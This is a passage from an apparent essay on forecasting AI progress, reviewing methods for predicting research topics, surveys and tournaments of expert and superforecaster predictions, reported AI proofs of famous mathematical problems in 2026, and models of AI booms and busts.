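"Reasoning" is also an old subject in AI. It passes the recency criterion because the keyword software first identified it as a label in 2024, so the criterion sometimes detects new labels instead of new ideas. By June 2026, when the paper appeared, reasoning models and agents were already well-known products, so a researcher hardly needed an early warning about them. State space models are a better test of foresight, because it was much less obvious that a rival to the Transformer would become more popular.

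It is too early to score these flags, but the conferences are already growing so fast that the flags may be too easy to meet. If all five conferences grew until 2028 at NeurIPS's 2026 rate of 49% a year, they would publish 3.3 times as many papers as in 2025, and a topic could "explode" even as its share of papers fell. Scoring the list by share as well as by count would account for this growth. A first check will be possible once someone has run the same keyword software on the 2026 proceedings.

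### Sealed bets

People who publish lists of emerging topics seldom go back to check them. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked for companies or public foresight programmes that had published an assessment of their own past lists and found none. In 2020, one academic group named ten research communities that it expected to grow exceptionally and said it would score them once it had data through 2021, but Gracia could not find the scores.

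The paper proposes a standard for such forecasts. A "bet" fixes the following before anyone can know the outcome:

- the date of the forecast and the full set of candidate topics;
- the length of the list, which is 20 topics;
- the rule that decides whether each topic succeeded or failed;
- the method for working out how well random picks from the same candidates would have done.

Gracia's rule compares the number of papers on a topic three years after the forecast with the number in the last full year before it. A topic is a "champion" if the count has at least tripled and reached 100, and a "failure" if it has fallen by at least 30%. It is important to count failures because a tool can find fast risers just by picking volatile topics, many of which then collapse.

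Gracia tried the rule on PubMed, a database of about 40 million medical records, with 20 picks a year from 2017 to 2022. The detector in the table is a program for finding emerging topics. It belongs to Loxyn, a French company in which Gracia has a financial interest.

| Method | Champions out of 120 | Failures out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
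| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |
| Random picks from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Loxyn's detector | 85 | 3 |

The detector found 47 times as many champions as random picks from all topics, but only 3.2 times as many as random picks from its own candidates. Most of its advantage therefore came from how it chose those candidates. Both comparisons are legitimate, but reporting only the larger one makes the tool seem much better at ranking topics than it is.

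The table also shows that a hit rate means little without a base rate. Only 1.7% of the medical topics tripled in the period Gracia used, while 13% of the AI topics exploded in Khanbayov and Kurban's test. A precision of 27% would be about 16 times the base rate for the medical topics, but it is only about twice the base rate for the AI topics.

Someone who tries hundreds of methods will find one that looks good by luck. To allow for this, Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept the best score among all the methods tried. The highest score from any shuffle was 47 champions, well short of the actual score of 85. Shuffling doesn't rule out other errors. Gracia reports that one revision of the detector seemed to work because its validation used data from after the forecast date, and that it did far worse without that data.

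To prove that a list existed on a given date, Gracia computes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. He records the fingerprint in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that is very hard to rewrite, and keeps the list secret until the forecast is judged. A forecaster could still seal dozens of lists this way and reveal only the best one. Gracia has declared six bets in advance, which helps, but the documents that record what was sealed are not public. Publishing the topics, as Khanbayov and Kurban did, is simpler and at least as safe.

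The standard is more useful than the evidence for the detector. Loxyn has not published how it works, and its developers knew the 2017–2022 outcomes while building it. Only two of the six bets test the exact program that found the 85 champions, and they are due to be settled in early 2029 and early 2030. Even a good result would apply only to medical papers, and Gracia warns against assuming that the detector would perform as well on other material.

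Khanbayov and Kurban's forecast meets only part of this standard. It names the topics and has a rule for success but no fixed list length. In 2028 someone could score all 126 topics, the ten in the paper's table of strongest candidates, or the five in the abstract, and might be tempted to choose whichever set did best.

### Which ideas will researchers combine?

Another approach is to forecast which pairs of ideas researchers will study together. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built a network from 143,000 papers posted up to 2020. They used software to extract 64,719 concepts from titles and abstracts, and linked two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both. They ranked 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely researchers were to study them together within one, three or five years. This kind of task is called *link prediction*.

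Two simple scores work surprisingly well. One adds together the links that each concept already has, since popular concepts keep acquiring new ones. The other counts the neighbours that the two concepts share. If no paper mentions both A and B, but 40 other concepts have links to both, the pair scores 40 and ranks above a pair with five shared neighbours. The best methods fed a selection of such counts into a machine learning program. Programs that had to find their own patterns in the network did worse.

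Krenn and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a method ranked a pair that later became linked above one that did not. Guessing would give 50%. The best methods reached 93%, and over 99% for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers. Most of the pairs a method flags may still be wrong, because only 1% to 3% of the pairs became linked. For example, a method with 93% accuracy might catch 80% of the true pairs while flagging 10% of the others. If 2% of the 10 million pairs became linked, it would flag 160,000 pairs correctly and 980,000 incorrectly, so only 14% of the flagged pairs would be correct.

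The network also contains only concepts that people have already named, so one built before 2017 could not have included the Transformer. Predicting a link does not show whether the combination will matter. Krenn and colleagues point out that the most predictable combinations may be the least surprising, while unexpected ones often have more impact. The method is therefore better at predicting ordinary research than breakthroughs.

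AUGUR tries to find topics before they have a name. Angelo Salatino, Francesco Osborne and Enrico Motta presented it in 2018, and it forms a large part of Salatino's thesis, *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019). It rests on the observation that existing topics tend to appear together in papers more and more often before a new topic emerges from them. The program works like this:

1. For each of five consecutive years, build a network in which topics are linked if they appear in the same paper. Weight each link by the number of such papers.
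2. Find groups of topics whose links are strengthening over the five years.
3. Report each group as the likely "ancestors" of a new topic.

The developers tested AUGUR on 1,408 topics that emerged between 2000 and 2011 by checking whether the groups it reported matched the topics' known ancestors. *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs* reports 86% precision and 76% recall for 1999, while none of the four rival methods had a recall above 11% in any year. According to *Ontology Extraction and Usage in the Scholarly Knowledge Domain* (2020), giving the program a map of how computer science topics are related improved a combined measure of precision and recall by more than 30%.

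AUGUR's precision then fell to 43% for 2006 and 9% for 2009. The developers' explanation, according to Gracia, is that many of the topics it predicted for the later years had not yet emerged when they compiled the list of correct answers. This is plausible, but precision would also have fallen if the method had stopped working. Enough time has now passed to find out by checking the old forecasts against papers published since.

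Even a correct AUGUR forecast is vague. It predicts that something new will come out of a certain group of topics, but someone still has to work out what it might be.

### Can language models do better?

LLMs can read thousands of abstracts and describe a future topic. Several benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) now measure how well LLMs and simpler methods forecast research.

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, sorted about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 into 202 topics. One task was to predict from the first year how much each topic's share of papers would change in the second. They scored the forecasts by R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than giving every topic the true average change. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line scored 0.15. The best method added up the h-indices of a topic's authors,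 a measure of how many well-cited papers each has written, on the idea that established researchers bring growth with them. It scored 0.17, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Its advantage over the straight line is tiny and comes from a single pair of years.

A method based on citations had the highest correlation with the actual changes, at 0.61, but an R² of −2.37. It put the topics in roughly the right order but got the size of the changes badly wrong. Such a method could help someone choose which topics to watch, but not estimate how many papers each will have.

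Ajith and colleagues also asked LLMs to write the title and abstract of a future paper from a list of its most influential references. GPT-5's abstracts averaged 5.6 on a 1 to 10 scale of similarity to the real abstract, while a randomly chosen reference averaged 4.3. The task is easier than real forecasting, because nobody has the reference list of a paper that doesn't exist yet. When they combined their methods to generate a year of imaginary papers, the results were less varied than the real literature. A forecaster who relies on LLMs for topic ideas may therefore get many versions of the same few suggestions.

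*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models' judgment more directly, with 500 tasks about fast-moving areas of AI. In a quarter of the tasks, the model chose which of a fixed set of research directions was most likely to gain momentum in the following months. In the rest, it had to identify a bottleneck, rank research plans or position a project for a suitable conference or journal. The models could consult only papers from before the cutoff date, and some worked as agents that searched for evidence before answering.

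The agents gave better-supported and more convincing answers, but their forecasts were hardly more accurate. With GPT-5.2, the score for agreement with later research rose from 0.62 to at most 0.65, while persuasiveness rose from 0.69 to 0.75. In one case, an agent built on another model scored 0.89 for the quality of its evidence but 0.20 for agreement with later research, because it put the problem that should have ranked first in last place. Extra checks between gathering evidence and deciding raised agreement by 0.03 on average. Tian and colleagues compared only LLM-based systems, so their results don't show whether any of them would beat a straight-line extrapolation.

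Vague forecasts can also look accurate. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) had models propose five research ideas at a time for 52 topics, then asked another LLM whether any paper from the next few months matched. When the models worked from a short summary of recent papers, at least one idea matched 76% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Qwen's ideas were also broader, and a broad idea such as "more efficient ways to train language models" would match some paper in almost any month. Li and colleagues could not tell how much of Qwen's lead came from breadth.

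*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests whether models can predict if and when an advance will happen, using a benchmark of 4,760 dated scientific events. Frontier models that reason well about science did not reliably forecast it well. Newer models have since overtaken those used in all these tests, so the scores will probably rise, but they will still need to be compared with those of a simple trend line and a random choice.

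### A procedure

The following steps will serve both to make a topic forecast and to audit someone else's:

1. *Define the event as a change in share.* For example, "world models" were 0.2% of papers at the five conferences in 2025, and a forecast might be that they will reach at least 0.4% in 2028.
2. *List every candidate before ranking any of them.* Merge singulars, plurals and synonyms, and save a dated copy of the data.
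3. *Fix the length of the list.* Twenty topics are enough to show whether a method has some skill.
4. *Find the base rate among similar topics.* Count how often topics of about the same size and age achieved the same rise in earlier periods.
5. *Try the simplest methods.* Rank the candidates by last year's growth, and separately by extending their trends in a straight line. Use a more complicated method only if it does better than both.
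6. *Test on several past years.* Use only data that someone would have had at the time, leave out the topics that inspired the method, and report how many methods were tried.
7. *Give each topic a probability and publish the list.* If the list has to stay secret, publish its fingerprint and say how many other lists exist.
8. *Score everything on the due date.* Report the hits, false alarms and misses, the topics that shrank, and what random picks from the same candidates would have achieved.

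## How well experts and forecasters have predicted AI breakthroughs

Paper counts are little help in predicting a breakthrough that nobody has published yet, so forecasters often ask experts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a leading expert, predicted that machines would be capable of every job in an organisation in less than 25 years. He also expected computers to match the brain's "problem-solving and information handling capabilities" within a decade. He thought more people would then work as "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers", and fewer as scientists and executives.

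His dates were badly wrong, but the order he expected, with desk work automated before manual work, looks more plausible now than it did for decades. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that equally optimistic predictions from that era about computer graphics and databases eventually came true. So it isn't safe to discount all enthusiasts' predictions about their own fields by the same amount, and AI predictions need to be judged on AI's own track record.

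### Collecting old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and reduced 95 of them to a single year in which the person expected AI comparable to a human mind. The years were widely scattered. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that people tended to expect AI in about twenty years regardless of when they made the prediction.

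They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives the theory little support.

Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they face the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI may wait decades to find out. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work, from insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not imminent.

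Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet when they compared predictions by experts and non-experts. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and when Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show that either group knew more, because people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it.

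The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks, because it leaves out most of the long-range predictions from the same period. Those predictions could not have failed by 2012 because their dates had not yet passed.

Collections of public predictions make the AI field look more optimistic than it is. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions. All six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, but they came from people who chose to make public statements. Donald Michie surveyed 67 AI and computing researchers in the 1970s, and AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* describes them as "not especially optimistic". Later surveys also tended to produce dates about a decade later than public statements from similar people.

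### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, has run several large surveys with colleagues. For the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. Some questions were about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

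Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. Respondents have put it much later each time:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which covered 2,778 researchers from a wider range of conferences and journals. ChatGPT was released in the year between this survey and the previous one, and over that year the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. But asking about full automation instead of HLMI still made the forecast about 70 years later, a much larger difference than the change in forecasts over seven years of AI research.

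The survey may have caused part of the gap by asking about four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, just before it asked about full automation. Thinking about a particular job may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't.

Asking for the probability of a breakthrough by a given year tends to produce later forecasts than asking when it will reach a given probability, though someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey that also re-contacted people from the 2016 survey, used both kinds of question. It asked how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was to exist in 10 years, for example, and how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%. The 2019 survey also used an easier definition of HLMI than the 2016 survey, requiring machines to beat the typical paid worker at only 90% of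 economically relevant tasks. The new respondents still gave 2060 as the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, almost the same as in 2016.

None of these predicted dates has arrived, so nobody can check how accurate they are. The surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, and of how those beliefs change when the questions are worded the same way each time, but they don't reliably indicate when a breakthrough will happen.

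### Forecasts with scores

Only forecasts of nearer events can be scored. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 people to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

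| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the gold medal, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts had 0.84, about the same as Christiano's. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same improvement in LLMs produced all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four.

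On other subjects, the forecasters expected progress too quickly. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat the program either.

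The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had together solved three, so the improvement was smaller than the percentages suggest.

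In 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase was 84% of what the median expert had expected over eight months. METR can measure a model only after a laboratory has built it, so some of that progress had probably happened before the survey began.

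In the same survey, experts predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 2050, assuming this happens this century. This is a prediction about other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword one of its early results after critics noticed that it had reported such a prediction as a probability, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

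People who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked 421 of its readers and followers to forecast 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
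| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%, which made those two forecasts easier because their starting values were out of date. The group also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the group's average Brier score on these three questions was 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, but they were no more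 accurate than those who expected it later.

The best-known overestimates of AI progress come from prominent individuals. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four predictions that missed their deadlines. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The other three were for 2025. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. The site selects the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about experts in general. The site also doesn't distinguish forecasts that were a year early from those that were wrong altogether.

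Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI models' test scores will improve and overestimate how quickly society will respond. A new model can raise a test score overnight, while hospitals and voters take longer to change. AI companies' revenue is an important exception, because even enthusiasts predicted only about half the actual amount.

### Surprised by the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it was 17 million lines long, written in a language that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several programs by the next day. A few days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus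 had been 2035, and a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. The 2035 estimate therefore probably lagged behind what they believed, though almost none of them can have expected a proof in 2026. As recently as July, the estimate was in the 2040s.

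Someone also asked a Claude model for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It estimated 0.05%, almost the same as the 0.06% implied by the historical rate for mathematical conjectures, and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. When the model reviewed its errors, it identified the largest as failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about a 40-day window without a reason, so the question suggested that a proof might already exist.

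Low forecasts about famous problems had usually been right. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, users gave a 0.8% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came. A forecaster with many such correct forecasts can look very accurate until an AI system solves one of these problems.

Markets may also overreact. Mowshowitz reports that the price of a real-money bet on someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. He called the jump an overreaction and thought the old price had been too low, but he had no strong opinion on the new one.

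In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at odds of three to one, that by 2030 no AI would be able to write papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* by itself. At those odds Besiroglu would break even on average if the chance of such an AI were 25%. Litt conceded in August 2026, although no such paper had yet appeared, because he expected one very soon. Explaining his error in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said he had noticed that the models lacked several skills that human mathematicians need. The models gained some of these skills faster than he expected and made up for others with abilities that no human has.

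### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that experts can't be relied on to foresee a breakthrough even when it is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the people doing the work could be so wrong, most of their colleagues would be even less accurate.

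The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to psychology experiments in which smoke seeped into a room. People who were alone usually reported it, but people in a group often watched each other and did nothing. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. He expected no equivalent for AGI, because researchers would always be able to argue about what the latest result meant. At a conference, he had asked panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered.

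The historical examples may have been chosen because they were spectacular. To know how often experts miss a breakthrough, one would also have to count the experts who said "fifty years" and were right, and those who saw a breakthrough coming, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented the idea. Fermi's 10% estimate was not clearly a mistake either, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

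Katja Grace replied to the social part of the argument in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. She argued that people often act on ambiguous evidence without an alarm, and that several weaker signals can together serve the same purpose as an alarm.

The Riemann hypothesis offers a partial test, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. After the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that no other mathematical result had been named so often as a "canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Others suggested that the problem might have been easier than everyone thought, the sort of dispute Yudkowsky had predicted. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, replied that better ways of building AI might then also be easier to find than expected.

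Even allowing for the objections, an expert's prediction that a breakthrough is distant is only weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 10% chance of coming within two years. Suppose also that experts would call it distant 60% of the time if it were coming within two years, and 90% of the time if it weren't. Hearing them call it distant should lower the forecast only to about 7%. The 60% is a guess, but the cases of the Wrights, Fermi and the mathematics of 2026 make a figure near zero hard to defend.

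### Language models as forecasters

LLMs forecast research topics only moderately well, and their skill at scientific reasoning has not made them reliable at predicting when advances will happen. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tested the narrower task of predicting which of two competing ideas from AI papers had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a model trained on thousands of earlier pairs chose correctly 64% of the time, while human experts did so 49% of the time, which is about chance. Leading models without the extra training did no better than chance on the full test. A trained model could help a laboratory decide what to try first, but it can only compare existing ideas.

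Language models come closer to human performance on general questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best appeared to beat the crowd but did much worse than a group of experts. Professional forecasters led bots in all four quarterly contests listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

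The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems had matched the median superforecaster by July 2026. For Cassi AI's system, the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap as large as the one observed would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters.

Tests on past events need more caution, because the answers may have leaked into the model's training data or search results. ForecastBench is also a test of general forecasting, and skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to breakthroughs, as the Claude model's 0.05% for the Riemann hypothesis suggests.

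### Combining a base rate, a trend and an expert median

Suppose that in September 2025 someone wanted to estimate the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Her forecast would cover 2.3 years, and she would have three sources of evidence.

1. *Base rate.* Six problems are open, and each has a 0.6% chance a year of being solved. Over 2.3 years the chance of at least one solution is about 8%. In a 2024 forecast, Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, users put the chance that AI would be the solver at 40%. Multiplying the two gives 3%.
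2. *Trend.* METR's time horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and doubling every seven months. If a solution takes ten working years, or 20,000 hours, the horizon has to double 14.3 times, which takes until the middle of 2033. If the date is uncertain by about four years either way (one standard deviation of a bell curve), the chance by the end of 2027 is 8%.
3. *Experts.* Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a LEAP survey of 277 experts, gives a median of 10%.

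The simple average of the three forecasts is 7%, and its Brier score can never be worse than the average of their separate scores. But the average can't exceed the highest of the three, and all of them are based on the assumption that progress will continue much as before. The experts' median also doesn't show how widely they disagree, since a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. She could allow for faster progress by giving a weight of 25% to a scenario in which the chance by 2027 is, say, 30%, which would raise her forecast to 13%.

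OpenAI released a solution to one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Alpöge's proof followed in November. The scores are:

| Forecast | Chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3% | 0.94 |
| Trend | 8% | 0.85 |
| Expert median | 10% | 0.81 |
| Simple average | 7% | 0.86 |
| Average with weight on a faster world | 13% | 0.76 |

Every row scores far worse than a 50% forecast would have. The last row does best, but anyone choosing its weights now already knows the outcome, and one event can't show that a method is good. The trend estimate failed because the length of time a person would need was the wrong measure of difficulty for an AI, much as Litt found. METR's horizon for the best public models had reached only 27 hours by November 2026, far short of 20,000.

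The scores also depend on what counts as solving a problem. Some LEAP experts gave low forecasts because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication to award its prizes. In December 2026 the institute called the Riemann proof historic but withheld the $1 million until mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). If the question had required a prize by the end of 2027, the answer would almost certainly be no, and the 7% forecast would score 0.005 instead of 0.86.

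## Forecasting the end of a boom

The formula that forecasts breakthroughs from past ones also works for busts. With an observation period of 70 years (1956 to 2026) and one virtual success, the chance of a field-wide bust in the next *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/70)^(−(S+1)), where S is the number of past busts.

| Past busts counted | Next year | Next five years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
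| One (late 1980s) | 2.8% | 13% | 23% |
| Two (1970s and late 1980s) | 4.2% | 19% | 33% |

Counting the 1970s as a bust raises the five-year forecast by almost half. Haigh's argument that the field grew through that decade is better supported, so 13% is the better starting point. Leaving out the virtual success lowers that forecast to 7%.

The formula treats every year alike, but a bust can only follow a boom. AI boomed for about seven years in the 1980s and has been booming for the 14 years since AlexNet. One bust in those 21 years gives a 35% chance of a bust in the next five years of boom, or 19% without the virtual success. Counting the 1970s as another ten boom years lowers the 35% to 26%. All these figures rest on a single bust, and a forecaster can defend anything from 7% to 35%.

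Forecasters can also apply Laplace's rule by counting each completed boom as one trial. If there has been one such boom and it ended in a bust, the rule gives a two-thirds chance that the present one will too. But the rule gives a chance of one half even with no past booms, so most of that figure is assumption. The rule also doesn't predict when the bust would come.

### Thirty-year cycles and hype cycles

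*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) describes a regular cycle of early successes followed by philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties, with peaks around 1958, 1988 and 2018. The first peak included Rosenblatt's perceptron and the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the claims made for such programs. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother criticised AI again, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people think. By 2018 others were criticising deep learning.

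This is a cycle in arguments about AI, which don't necessarily rise and fall with funding or research. Its dates are also imprecise. Chauvet lists the first round of criticism under 1958, but that round includes Dreyfus's criticism, which Chauvet says began in the early 1960s, and Minsky and Papert's 1969 book. Lighthill's 1973 report, the best-known critique, falls halfway between two peaks.

An apparently regular cycle is easy to find in three peaks because, even with firm dates, they provide only two gaps. Suppose the first and last peaks are 60 years apart and the middle one falls at random between them. The middle peak has a 10% chance of landing within three years of the midpoint. If a historian can choose the middle peak from five candidate events, the chance that at least one lands that close is 41%.

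Small errors in the dates also ruin the forecast. If the true gaps were 25 and 35 years, their average would still be 30 years. But assuming that gaps follow a bell curve, a standard 95% prediction interval for the next gap would run from below zero to 140 years.

The best-known general account of booms is the hype cycle, from the research firm Gartner. Senator lists its five stages:

1. *Innovation trigger*
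2. *Peak of inflated expectations*
3. *Trough of disillusionment*
4. *Slope of enlightenment*
5. *Plateau of productivity*

The names set no length for any stage and no measurable boundary between one stage and the next. Anyone who says that a technology has "entered the trough" still has to say what fell, and by how much. It is also doubtful how many technologies follow the sequence. The earlier history supplies a few cases:

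| Technology | Trough | What came afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | American funding dried up after 1966 | Recovery, decades later |
| Neural networks | Out of favour after 1969 and again in the 1990s | Dominance after 2012 |
| Expert systems | Market collapsed around 1990 | Rules survived inside other software |
| Artificial life | Faded in the 1990s | No recovery as a field |
| Relational databases | No comparable collapse | Steady commercial success |

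These examples show that a trough can last decades, come twice, never end or never happen, but they are hand-picked, so they can't show what share of technologies recover. A proper test would take every technology that Gartner placed at the peak of its hype cycle ten or fifteen years ago and count how many went through the remaining stages in order.

Senator judged in 2025 that generative AI was just approaching its peak. Corporate investment more than doubled that year, which fits his judgment but would also fit the early part of a much longer boom equally well.

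### A model that produces busts

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, try to explain why booms turn into busts. Their model of a single technology tracks supply (*x*), demand that nobody has yet satisfied (*y*) and investment (*z*). A prime mark stands for a rate of change:

- *x*′ = *bz* − *dx*. Investment adds to supply, and existing supply wears out.
- *y*′ = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*. Demand grows towards the market's capacity, *u*, and supply uses it up.
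- *z*′ = *αxy* − *cz*. Sales attract investment, which fades unless new sales replace it.

The important parameter, *α*, sets how quickly supply meets demand and how strongly the resulting sales attract investment. The model produces a bust because investment takes time to become supply. Products sell well while demand is high, so investment rises. By the time that investment has added to supply, earlier sales have used up much of the demand. Sales then drop, investment falls and supply wears out, until demand recovers and the cycle repeats. Ecologists use similar equations for predators and prey.

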